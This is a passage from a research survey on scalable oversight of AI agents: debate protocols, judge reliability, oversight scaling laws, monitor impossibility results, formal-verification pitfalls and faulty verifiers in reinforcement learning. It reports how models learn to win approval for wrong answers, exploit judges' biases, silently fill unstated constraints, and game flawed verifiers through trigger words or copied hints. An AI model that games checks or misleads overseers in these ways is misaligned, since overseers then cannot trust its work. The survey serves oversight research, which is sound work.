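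Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the single line of argument but change Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each of them a probability of being true. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If he doubts the program, he can give many of the claims low probabilities, and Alice has to show that one of those probabilities is unreasonable, which she cannot reliably do if she does not know where the flaw is either.

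An honest Alice could also lose this way, because Bob can be sceptical of sound work. The protocol therefore protects her only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not overturn the conclusion. Suppose her argument has 100 independent steps and depends on all of them. If Bob lowers each step from certain to 99% likely, the chance that they all hold falls to 37%, so the argument is unstable. An argument backed by many overlapping tests, any of which could fail without overturning the conclusion, is much safer.

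Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest prover with a stable argument wins against any estimator. They also prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the prover's argument is stable, using about as much computation as the prover. The protocol therefore rejects some correct work to avoid accepting incorrect work, like a cautious world model in guaranteed safe AI. Its definition of stability was also hard to get right. An early version contained an error that invalidated the main theorem, and three of the co-authors found and repaired it.

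If a debate goes well, the judge can be left with very little to check. In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples, a coding system proposes a large change and a reviewing system argues against it. The dispute narrows from the whole change to one function, then to one call to a software library, and finally to which version of the library the company is running. A person can look that up without reading the change.

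### Whether debate helps the judge

Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. That same year, Kenton and colleagues gave judges the full problem in mathematics, coding and logic, and found weak effects or none. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that some of the earlier gains may come from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked. Some also come from a weak comparison, since experimenters often forced the consultant to defend a wrong answer.

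Their own experiments removed both advantages. One model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model, which could see everything, judged it. Adding the critic raised the judge's score in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two. The judge improved mostly by approving fewer wrong solutions. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. With only five pairings, this explanation is still a hypothesis. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one good critique may be enough.

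The largest recent study of human judges gives debate more support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five experimental conditions to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange of arguments and chose again.

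| Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains from debate are statistically significant. Pooling votes helped, but letting people discuss the debate added nothing. Among the AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%.

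Guessing would have scored 50%, so a single human judge's verdict after a debate is still a poor basis for approving important work. Such verdicts might work better as a training signal, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of debates. However, systematic mistakes don't cancel out, and a debater can learn to cause them during training.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) looked for mistakes of this kind in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer, add jargon or logical fallacies, or rely on a first impression. Among 369 judges, this shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, whether that side was accusing the guilty person or an innocent one. The study could not establish the effect of any one technique.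 It also used only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so average rhetoric may have less effect. But training also selects for whatever sways the judge, so the results from these selected rewrites are still a reason for concern.

### When debaters outgrow the judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker, fixed AI judge. When the judge read only the solution, the model soon learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, a critic was also trained to argue that the solution was wrong, and it gained whatever the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers,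 so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the latter two.

It did so only because Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's objections. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they also stop a critic from explaining a complicated fault. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless restrictions like these prevent it.

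Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight holds up as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to get past it, and gave each model a separate rating for each role. The ratings work as in chess. An overseer with rating E_G beats an opponent with rating E_H with probability

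p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

If the opponent's rating in the game is 400 points higher, p is 1/11, or about 9%. Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight of a system 400 points ahead in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 10.0% of the time in a game about finding hidden faults in code. The debate figure is well above 9% because, on the main set of questions, the judges improved with general ability while the debaters hardly did. Success rates fall further against stronger systems.

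These estimates allow for a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every link has to hold, so if each of ten links holds with probability 0.95, the whole chain holds with probability 0.60. This is one answer to the question that Leike and colleagues left open, since it shows that errors accumulate unless something corrects them. The debate figure also depends on the debaters opposing each other, because Engels and colleagues did not test debaters that cooperate to deceive the judge.

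### Dividing the judging between people and AI

Another way to use less human attention is to send people only the cases where they do better than the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this on 1,918 sentences written by an AI model. An AI fact-checker correctly judged the accuracy of 87.7% of them, and individual people 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

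Help from the AI raised accuracy again, to 91.3%, when the AI showed people only its search results and quotations. When it also showed its verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much. But as people became more practised, this evidence stopped helping, and the kinds of help that steered them more towards an answer made them less accurate.

The AI decided 1,638 sentences without human review and got about 125 of them wrong. In the best arrangement, about 167 errors remained in total, so about three-quarters of them were in sentences that nobody reviewed. Better help for reviewers can't reduce these errors, because the AI's confident mistakes never reach a reviewer.

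### Errors where reviewers do not look

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that training makes this kind of problem worse. They consider the plan to have AI agents do alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, and they assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage the work. The problem arises on tasks with no clear standard of success, where human judgement is systematically wrong. If developers train agents to win reviewers' approval, the agents stop making the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers tend to miss.

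Suppose an agent's work contains 100 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 91 out of 110, or 83%. Now suppose training removes as many errors of each type as the reviewers caught. That leaves 10 obvious errors and 9 subtle ones, of which the same reviewers would catch about 10, or 52%. The work is much better, but reviewers who judge the agent by how many errors they find would overestimate how good it is.

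Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect hidden errors. Agents may make mistakes unlike human ones, and may eventually use arguments that no person can follow. They may also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

Bowkis and colleagues consider debate and recursive reward modelling as possible remedies and find two gaps. The first is that breaking a hard judgement into parts may leave parts that are still hard, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. They accept that breaking the task up is worthwhile if each part is easier than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in this kind of research.

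The second gap is in putting the parts back together. Suppose each of ten studies has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is 20%. Existing protocols have no good way to distinguish these cases. The manager's 5,000 matching invoices present the same problem because they look like 5,000 pieces of evidence but share one blind spot.

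The argument is stronger when mistakes take longer to come to light. Bowkis and colleagues stress that alignment research may get no second chance, because a wrong conclusion could lead a company to release a dangerous system. A wrong tax bill, by contrast, leads to a complaint, and the manager can add a test. The argument also applies to upstream control, because agents can train against a verifier too.

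### Comparison with upstream control

The three methods ask different things of the person in charge.

| | Recursive reward modelling | Debate | Upstream control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person judges | A piece of work, with helpers' reports on it | Which side argued better, often on one narrow point | The mandate, the constraints and the verifier |
| How often | For a sample of attempts in training | For a sample of debates in training | Before the run, and at each revision |
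| What skill it takes | Weighing reports and noticing what they leave out | Checking a specific claim and resisting rhetoric | Knowing the subject well enough to foresee unusual cases |
| How an error shows itself | A helper reports it | The opponent points to it | A test fails |
| When an error stays hidden | No helper looks at that aspect | The opponent cannot find it, or the judge does not believe it | No test covers the case |

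The main advantage of debate is that the person does not have to think of every problem beforehand. A critic that reads the agent's edit to the invoicing program could name a customer whose tax rate changed on the 15th and show that the new program charges the old rate for the rest of the month. The manager can check that claim against one invoice.

The disadvantage of debate is the time it takes. If an agent makes 1,000 changes a week and a person spends five minutes on a debate about each, the debates take 83 hours. Irving and colleagues foresaw this and proposed training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, so that people judge only some of the debates. They also note that a trained system can answer without a debate. In either case, most outputs are used without a person having judged them. The model that predicts verdicts has become a verifier, and people control it through the examples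 and instructions that shaped it.

It is too early to say whether debate or recursive reward modelling would suit working agents better. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) does not rank them, because open-ended work often lacks clear answers to test them against.

Debate also depends on upstream decisions in a more basic way, because somebody has to write its rules. In the digit experiment, making the liar commit to one answer helped the honest side by more than 14 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues' debates worked only with a word limit. Even making the systems oppose each other is open to question. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that two AI experts who disagree should look for the truth together instead of defending fixed positions. A person who chooses among such rules, or tells the judge what counts as winning, is designing a verifier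 and, like the manager with the test suite, can make mistakes that affect every later verdict.

The methods can also be combined by applying debate to the upstream documents. Before the invoicing agent starts, one system could defend the mandate and the tests while another attacks them. The attacker might point out that none of the 5,000 invoices comes from a month with a rate change, which the manager can confirm from a calendar. Leike and colleagues suggest something similar, an agent that looks for gaps in an evaluation. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a single strong critique might provide most of the benefit, as long as the manager checks it.

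The critic should be a different model from the agent, and even then it can only raise problems it can know about. If the tax authority has not yet announced a new kind of rate, or the manager has never told anyone that one large customer pays under a special agreement, neither debater can bring it up.

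## What cannot be settled in advance

A good critic might have found the gap in the invoicing tests before the agent started. But some gaps remain however long people work on a mandate and its verifier, and for a few of these there is a mathematical proof that they cannot be closed.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it does not state what each party should do in every situation that could arise. Almost all contracts are incomplete. Nobody can foresee every situation, and writing terms for all the foreseeable ones would often cost more than the disputes it would prevent. Some terms would also be useless, because no court could tell whether anyone had kept them.

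Contracts between people work despite their gaps because the law supplies implied terms, such as a duty to act in good faith, and custom and ordinary decency cover a lot more. If a manager tells a programmer to make the monthly billing run finish in under an hour, the programmer knows that customers must still pay the right tax, although nobody said so. A programmer who is unsure can ask, and could lose their job over a bad guess.

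An agent's mandate is an incomplete contract, with less support for filling its gaps than an ordinary contract has. The agent has read plenty about law and custom, but it must still notice a gap in its mandate, work out how to fill it based on law, custom or what the manager would want, and ask when it cannot tell. A longer mandate helps only up to a point. Employers who pay by measured output tend to get less of whatever they do not measure, and using a verifier can likewise lead an agent to neglect whatever is not tested.

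In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents deal with such gaps. They removed or blurred one kind of information at a time in 48 computer tasks and ran 20 combinations of model and agent software on every version. The agents got no replies to their questions. Each run was judged against the full original instructions, including any the agent never saw.

| What the instructions left out | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Both |
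|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal is easy to notice because the work doesn't get done, but when constraints are missing, the agent finishes as often as before, and a manager who looks only at finished work sees nothing wrong. Agents rarely asked about unclear limits. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions the agents did ask would have raised compliance only from 4.7% to 9.4%.

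The agents could not always have guessed the missing limits, and a person might have broken some of them too. The 4.7% is therefore better evidence for the importance of writing constraints down than for poor judgement by agents. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests judgement more fairly, because its agents could discover the unstated limits by exploring. The best of 16 models from early 2026 passed 48.3% of 205 scenarios. Agents may also fill a gap without telling anyone. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found that research agents given a vague question may return a well-cited answer to a different one, usually with no sign that information was missing.

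### Identical records

Better judgement would fill many of these gaps, but it cannot supply a fact the agent cannot observe. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a simple result about such facts in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. A system's *record* is everything it can read: its inputs, outputs, intermediate states and logs. A *monitor* is anything that reads only this record and decides whether the system has kept to its goal. An *anchor* is a point where information or judgement from outside the record enters.

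Suppose an agent writes a paper whose bibliography lists an article with authors, a title, a journal and a year. In one possible world, the article exists. In another, it does not, but the agent's record is the same down to the last character. The proof takes three steps:

1. The monitor gets the same input in both worlds.
2. It therefore gives the same verdict in both.
3. The right verdicts differ, so the monitor is wrong in one of them.

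A more intelligent monitor would not help, and neither would nine more monitors reading the same record. Guessing does not help either. A monitor that passes this record with probability x wrongly passes the fake article with probability x and wrongly rejects the real one with probability 1 − x, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A search of the published literature settles the matter because it supplies the missing fact.

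The tax shortcut fits the same pattern. The agent's log and its 5,000 matching invoices look the same whether the tax authority changes rates only on the first of the month or on any day. If the agent can read the authority's calendar, it can tell the two cases apart.

The result applies only where two such cases are possible, which someone has to establish for each use. It also applies only to verdicts that must always be right. A monitor that flags unusual citations could still catch most fakes, and people can measure what share it catches by checking a sample of citations against the literature.

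### Whether a system will keep its goal forever

Li and colleagues' second result, on prediction, relies on the *halting problem*. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop.

No certifier can always determine whether a system will keep its assigned goal, because that would require solving the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program P, one can build a system that pursues its assigned goal while running P in the background, and that switches to a different goal if P ever stops. This system keeps its goal forever exactly when P never stops, so a certifier that could determine whether it keeps its goal could also determine whether P stops.

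This result rules out only a certifier that handles every system in a class including these artificial ones, predicts an unlimited future, always answers and is never wrong. Relaxing any of these demands removes the obstacle. A certifier may return "don't know", or predict only a fixed number of steps ahead, which simulation can do for the systems in the proof. It may also accept only programs written in a form that is easy to analyse. A billing program that runs for an hour each month and then stops is a much easier case than the theorem describes, so the theorem doesn't show that anyone needs to watch the invoicing agent.

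### How far apart checks can be

If people cannot certify a long run beforehand, they can check it at intervals. Li and colleagues calculate how long those intervals may be. Divide the run into steps, where a step might be one cycle of editing, testing and retrying. Let p be the lowest probability that a step is right, given that the earlier ones were. Then L steps in a row are all right with probability at least p^L. Suppose people want this to be at least some target τ (the Greek letter tau):

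p^L ≥ τ

L ln p ≥ ln τ

L ≤ ln τ / ln p

The inequality turns round in the last line because p is below 1, which makes ln p negative. The longest interval is the largest whole number that satisfies it:

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, this is 0.693/0.0513 = 13.5, so a check is due every 13 steps.

| Each step is right with probability | Steps between checks, τ = 0.5 | Steps between checks, τ = 0.9 |
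|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 105 |

If each of the invoicing agent's 400 actions counts as a step and p is 0.99, the manager makes 6 checks for the lower target and 40 for the higher one. At 0.95, the higher target takes 200 checks, which is close to output approval. At 0.999, the lower target takes only one check, at the end of the job. More reliable agents need fewer checks, and the formula sets no minimum.

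A target of 0.5 is lax, since up to half of the intervals may contain an error by the time they are checked. The result therefore depends heavily on the checker. Let q be the probability that a check finds and corrects an existing error. An interval ends correctly with probability at least p^L + (1 − p^L)q. For 100 steps with p = 0.95 and eight checks, the chance that at least one check leaves an error behind is at most 3.8% if q is 0.99. That limit rises to 33% if q is 0.9 and to 89% if q is 0.5.

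With q at 0.99, a single check after all 100 steps has a limit of only 1.0%. Li and colleagues warn that these limits cannot be used to rank the two schedules. The 3.8% includes errors that someone repairs later, and the comparison assumes that a reviewer is as good at checking 100 steps as 13. The better reason to check during a run is that some actions, such as sending invoices to customers, are hard to undo.

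p and q are also hard to know, because measuring them requires a trustworthy standard from outside the record. If every checkpoint runs the manager's 5,000 invoices, q for the tax shortcut is zero, so checking more often does not help.

### Where checks during the run can stop

Li and colleagues sort tasks into five tiers by how well someone can verify the output, how far errors spread and whether people can undo them, how contested the goal is, and how accountable someone must be for the result.

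| Tier | Examples | Where outside information or judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanically verifiable | Proof checking, reconciling payments | Review of the specification and verifier before the run |
| Statistically auditable | Recommendations, sorting content | Regular audits of samples against reliable labels |
| Long and open-ended | Automated operations, self-driving cars | Spaced checks, checks before irreversible actions, automatic safeguards |
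| Goal-setting | Research agendas, policy goals | People authorise the goal, with analysis and advice from AI |
| Needing an answerable person | Medical sign-off, court decisions | A person with enough evidence, time and power signs at the end |

Checks during the run can approach zero only in the first tier, and only for the properties that the verifier covers. One job can belong to several tiers. Checking that the new invoicing program compiles belongs in the first tier, but checking that it bills correctly belongs in the second, because the 5,000 invoices are only a sample. Edits to the live customer database belong in the third, and deciding whether to round bills in the customer's favour belongs in the fourth. Purely upstream control is therefore safe for less of the job than the manager's three documents suggest.

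The high, medium and low grades behind these tiers are judgements, and the tiers do not follow from the theorems. The tiers are most useful as a reminder to divide a job into parts before deciding how to supervise it.

### Does a person have to supply what is missing?

Li and colleagues' theorems do not establish their conclusion that human judgement is an "ineliminable structural requirement" for AI systems that serve human purposes. The result on identical records shows that outside information is needed, and a literature database can supply it. In one of their examples, an agent has to update a particular online service that it can reach only through a nickname. If a hidden table may link the nickname to the wrong service, the agent's record cannot show which service it changed. Authenticated identity data solves this problem without a person.

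The halting result does not give people a special role either, because no computer can settle every case and nobody has shown that people can. Li and colleagues approach the subject through Turing's 1939 work on strengthening a formal system by repeatedly adding the statement that it is consistent. No mechanical test can always identify the valid ways of continuing this process, and Turing called the capacity to recognise them "intuition". Li and colleagues concede that it would take a separate argument to show that human overseers supply this intuition.

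The human role rests instead on a claim about authority. Li and colleagues take the goal to be whatever the *principal* (the person or institution entitled to set it) stipulates. Clarifying what the principal already intends requires only information, but changing the goal requires the principal's authority. An AI system that changes the goal without permission has therefore drifted, however good the new goal is.

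This is reasonable, but much of the conclusion is already in the definition. It also guarantees only formal authority, which a manager keeps even when signing whatever the agent drafts. Li and colleagues add that whoever signs needs adequate evidence, time and powers, which would exclude this manager, but that requirement comes from work on meaningful human control, not from their theorems. They also leave open whether the principal's standard is legitimate.

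The argument for asking people is stronger when the missing fact is what they want. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) describes this as the part of oversight that people may be unable to hand over. A tax calendar doesn't show whether the manager would accept a slower program in exchange for simpler code. An agent could often predict the answer from old emails, but if the manager has never considered the question, there may be no answer to predict yet, and someone has to decide.

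### A proof of the wrong statement

Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof, comes closest to removing people from the checking. The computer scientist Clark Barrett points out in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that tests never show whether another problem remains. A proof, however, rules out every problem of the kind its statement covers.

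Lean, a widely used proof assistant, has a small core program called the kernel that checks each step of a proof. The kernel "only checks proofs, not statements" (*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, 2026), so a flawless proof can still prove something other than what its author meant. In an example from *Lean Atlas* (2026), someone asks an AI system to formalise "3/2 = 1.5", and the system doesn't specify the type of number. Lean assumes whole numbers, for which division rounds down, and the system produces a valid proof that 3/2 = 1.

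Mistakes like this can be common. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) describes a test of Aristotle, an AI prover, on 823 textbook problems. Aristotle produced a complete, checked proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of the formal statements were right. One problem asked for a proof that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole number in exactly one way. Aristotle proved that they can balance it but left out "in exactly one way". The author was promoting a competing tool, which scored 97.4%, and the systems date from March 2026. The useful finding is how far the rate of checked proofs can exceed the rate of correct statements.

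*Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports adding an automatic check for each known kind of mistake and finding that each new check let the next kind through. In one case, the definition of a mathematical term was "True". In another, the formal theorem covered only one direction of an "if and only if".

A proof's assumptions need to be read too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a few lines of nonsense that Lean marked as a correct proof of the theorem. The trick used a bug outside the kernel and an option that makes Lean trust its compiler. That trust appeared in Lean's list of the proof's assumptions, so anyone who read the list could have caught the trick. Lean's developers fixed the bug within days.

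A different mistake is to treat a formal proof as a check on the written argument that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The formal theorem still holds as stated, but Lean's approval does not verify the written argument. They also prove that translating mathematics faithfully into formal language is, in general, even harder than the halting problem. Like Li and colleagues' theorem, this rules out a method that always works, but not methods that usually work.

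### When the statement is easier to read than the work

Miranda proposes that people check the question and leave the answer to the verifier. Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, is close to an ideal case. According to Anthropic, its AI model Claude took 11 days to write a complete Lean proof, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody has to read them to know what the proof establishes, because the statement uses only whole numbers, addition, powers and equality, and a program confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib, the community's main library.

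Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, describes a case where a short statement doesn't help. The conjecture connects the Monster, an enormous algebraic structure, with a function from a distant area of mathematics. The formal theorem is three lines long, but its symbols are defined in two code repositories too large to inspect quickly. The repositories represented one of the central objects in different ways, so Guu's team had to prove that the versions matched. A reader who knows what "MonsterGroup" should mean still has to check how the code defines it.

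Guu illustrates the danger with an invented library that defines "IsPrime" as "prime and greater than 3". The library can then contain a correct proof that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who trusts the name would wrongly believe this of 2 and 3 as well. Later updates can also change a definition without breaking any proof, so somebody has to keep checking the definitions. Guu concludes that most users will have to trust the experts who maintain each library.

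The length of a statement is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to check. The difficulty depends on how much a reader has to learn to understand its terms, and on whether people the reader trusts have already checked the definitions. Ordinary software often does badly on both counts. "Every invoice line must carry the tax rate in force on its date" looks simple, but "the rate in force" may involve exemptions, refunds and special agreements. A specification that spells out all of these could be as long as the program. *The Specification Spectrum* calls this a "specification inversion", in which someone must write a complete account of correct behavior before anyone can prove that the system is correct.

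People also make mistakes when they check specifications. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of formal specifications for small programming tasks, found 21 that were based on a misreading of the task and four that left out an unusual case. It warns that even a person who examines the specification directly can miss subtle errors.

AI can take over some of this reading too. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system in which one model translates the Lean code back into plain language and a judge model decides whether the formal version captures the original statement. The user sees the result and can ask for changes. This should catch a missing "in exactly one way", but it cannot help when the original has more than one meaning.

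*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, mentions a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős whose answer depends on how "density" is defined. An AI system disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third. Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, reviewed every machine-formalised statement in the paper's own set of 68 conjectures. Where a problem could mean several things, Bloom chose the version that best captured its spirit.

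## Experiments with faulty verifiers

Suppose a test passes correct work 90% of the time and always passes one kind of wrong work. An agent that is always correct scores 0.90 and an agent that always cheats in that way scores 1.00, so training on the score favours cheating.

The test could look excellent before training. If only one early attempt in 200 cheats, a sample of early work will contain hardly any accepted errors, but training then makes the cheat common. Upstream control depends on the verifier, so it matters how often this happens and whether anyone would notice.

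### Random and systematic errors

Some errors do much less harm. Suppose a test passes each correct piece of work with probability a and each wrong piece with probability b, whatever the work contains. If a share c of the work is correct, the average score is

b + (a − b)c

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, this is 0.2 + 0.7c, so being correct more often always increases it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) develops the theory of such random errors. According to the summary of its result in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), learning can succeed when a is greater than b and collapses when a is smaller.

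Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested faulty verifiers by training Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to write short Python programs. They chose groups of attempts at random and reversed every test result in those groups. With no reversals, the trained model scored 0.890 on new problems. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, but performance dropped substantially at 40%. At 20%, four in five updates move the model in the right direction and one moves it in the opposite direction, so the average update is 60% as large as it would be without reversals. Results varied between training runs, so the true loss at 20% could be as high as 2.9 points, and every run used the same 90 test problems.

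Real verifiers tend to make the same mistake every time, and Plesner and colleagues state that their random reversals do not model such blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a small AI judge, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's real performance peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. With a larger judge, performance peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests, though they ran each judge only once. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also disputes earlier claims that training tolerates noise, arguing that random noise is a poor model of rule-based verifiers and that one supposedly noisy training set contained correct answers.

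Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals. Training with a correct verifier raised the share of right answers from about 20% to 90%. They then introduced one defect at a time into the verifier.

| Defect in the verifier | Effect on the share of right answers |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes at moderate rates | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
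| Rejects correct answers written in English | Rose more slowly |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Levelled off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levelled off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Fell almost to zero |

Verifiers that wrongly rejected work did less damage because the models could learn to avoid rejection but still had to answer correctly. One model switched to Chinese, and the other fooled the language detector by repeating English words. The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different habits. A model that opened with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, while one that wrote "python" produced imitation code and made up the code's output.

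A verifier's overall error rate did not predict how much damage it did. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results.

Experiments with planted defects may exaggerate the problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model once with an existing set of programming tests and once with a much larger set for the same tasks. The original tests rewarded programs with real bugs and made progress look better than it was. The larger set removed that inflation but made the model only slightly more capable, so the main effect of the faulty tests here was to make the scores misleading.

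### When the score rises and correctness falls

Cheating can spread even if it earns no more than correct work. In Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the verifier accepts all correct work and some wrong work, and gives both a score of 1. Let p be the share of attempts it accepts and q the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. The share of all attempts that are correct is then

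C = p(1 − q)

Suppose training raises p from 0.60 to 0.80 and q from 0.30 to 0.50. The score rises by 20 points, but C falls from 0.42 to 0.40. At any moment, C changes at the rate

dC/dt = (1 − q) dp/dt − p dq/dt

The first term is the correct work gained as the verifier accepts more attempts, and the second is the correct work lost as a larger share of the accepted attempts is wrong. Reward rises while correctness falls whenever the second term is larger.

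Moya and colleagues attribute the growth of q to two effects. *Hack bias* occurs because training reinforces whatever it has already rewarded, so errors that make up much of the accepted work get much of the reinforcement. *Correctness-to-hack leakage* occurs when a change that favours correct work over rejected work also favours accepted errors over correct work. If the verifier in the invoicing case rejects slow programs, for example, training favours fewer tax-rate lookups, which helps sound rewrites but helps the once-per-customer shortcut even more. Leakage can also be negative. If most rejected programs mishandle dates, training favours careful date handling, which works against the shortcut.

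Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which to adjust the model's parameters to make correct work, accepted errors and rejected work more likely. Then q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is leakage, which is positive when the two differences point in broadly the same direction. The second is hack bias, which is never negative and grows with q.

In a simulation where the verifier accepted two-thirds of attempts at the start, the outcome depended on what share of the accepted attempts were wrong. When 10% were wrong, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The outcome also depended on leakage. Moya and colleagues kept the starting share at 30% and the starting hack bias at 1.2, and varied leakage by changing only the rejected answers. Correctness fell early when leakage was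 +1, fell later at −1, and rose steadily at −3.

### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

The earlier argument about identical records also applies to training. Moya and colleagues assume a record of every prompt, response, score and parameter update. The verifier gives an accepted response the same score whether it is right or wrong, so training runs the same way and leaves the same record in either case.

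Knowing that the verifier makes errors isn't enough to correct them. Suppose it accepts both sound rewrites and tax shortcuts, and imagine a second world with the same record in which the shortcuts are right and the rewrites wrong. A method that uses only the record must label a given program the same way in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. Trying to reduce errors without identifying them fails for the same reason, because an update that makes shortcuts rarer removes errors in one world and correct work in the other. A common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, can also slow the growth of errors only by limiting every kind of change.

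These proofs show only that no guarantee holds in every possible world, and knowledge of the task can rule out some of those worlds. A manager who knows that tax rates can change mid-month knows that the shortcut is wrong without looking at any outputs. Upstream control works well in such cases, but only for faults that somebody has thought of.

### What audits add

An audit checks whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to adjust training so that the errors found become less likely. Correct and incorrect responses depend on the same parameters, so a crude adjustment could suppress both. To prevent this, the researchers remove the part of the adjustment that would change how fast acceptance grows. Every accepted response is either correct or incorrect, so if acceptance grows at the same rate and incorrect responses grow more slowly, correct ones must grow faster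 by the same amount. If only a random quarter of accepted responses are audited, each error found counts four times, which keeps the estimate right on average but makes it noisier.

The experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt gave rules for replacing six digits with pairs of digits, and the model had to write all twelve new digits. The verifier checked only the last two. The prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were correct but which had at least one earlier digit wrong, so copying it always passed. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that fail the check.

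| | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| After 20 rounds, no audits | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Audits of all accepted responses | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Audits of half | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
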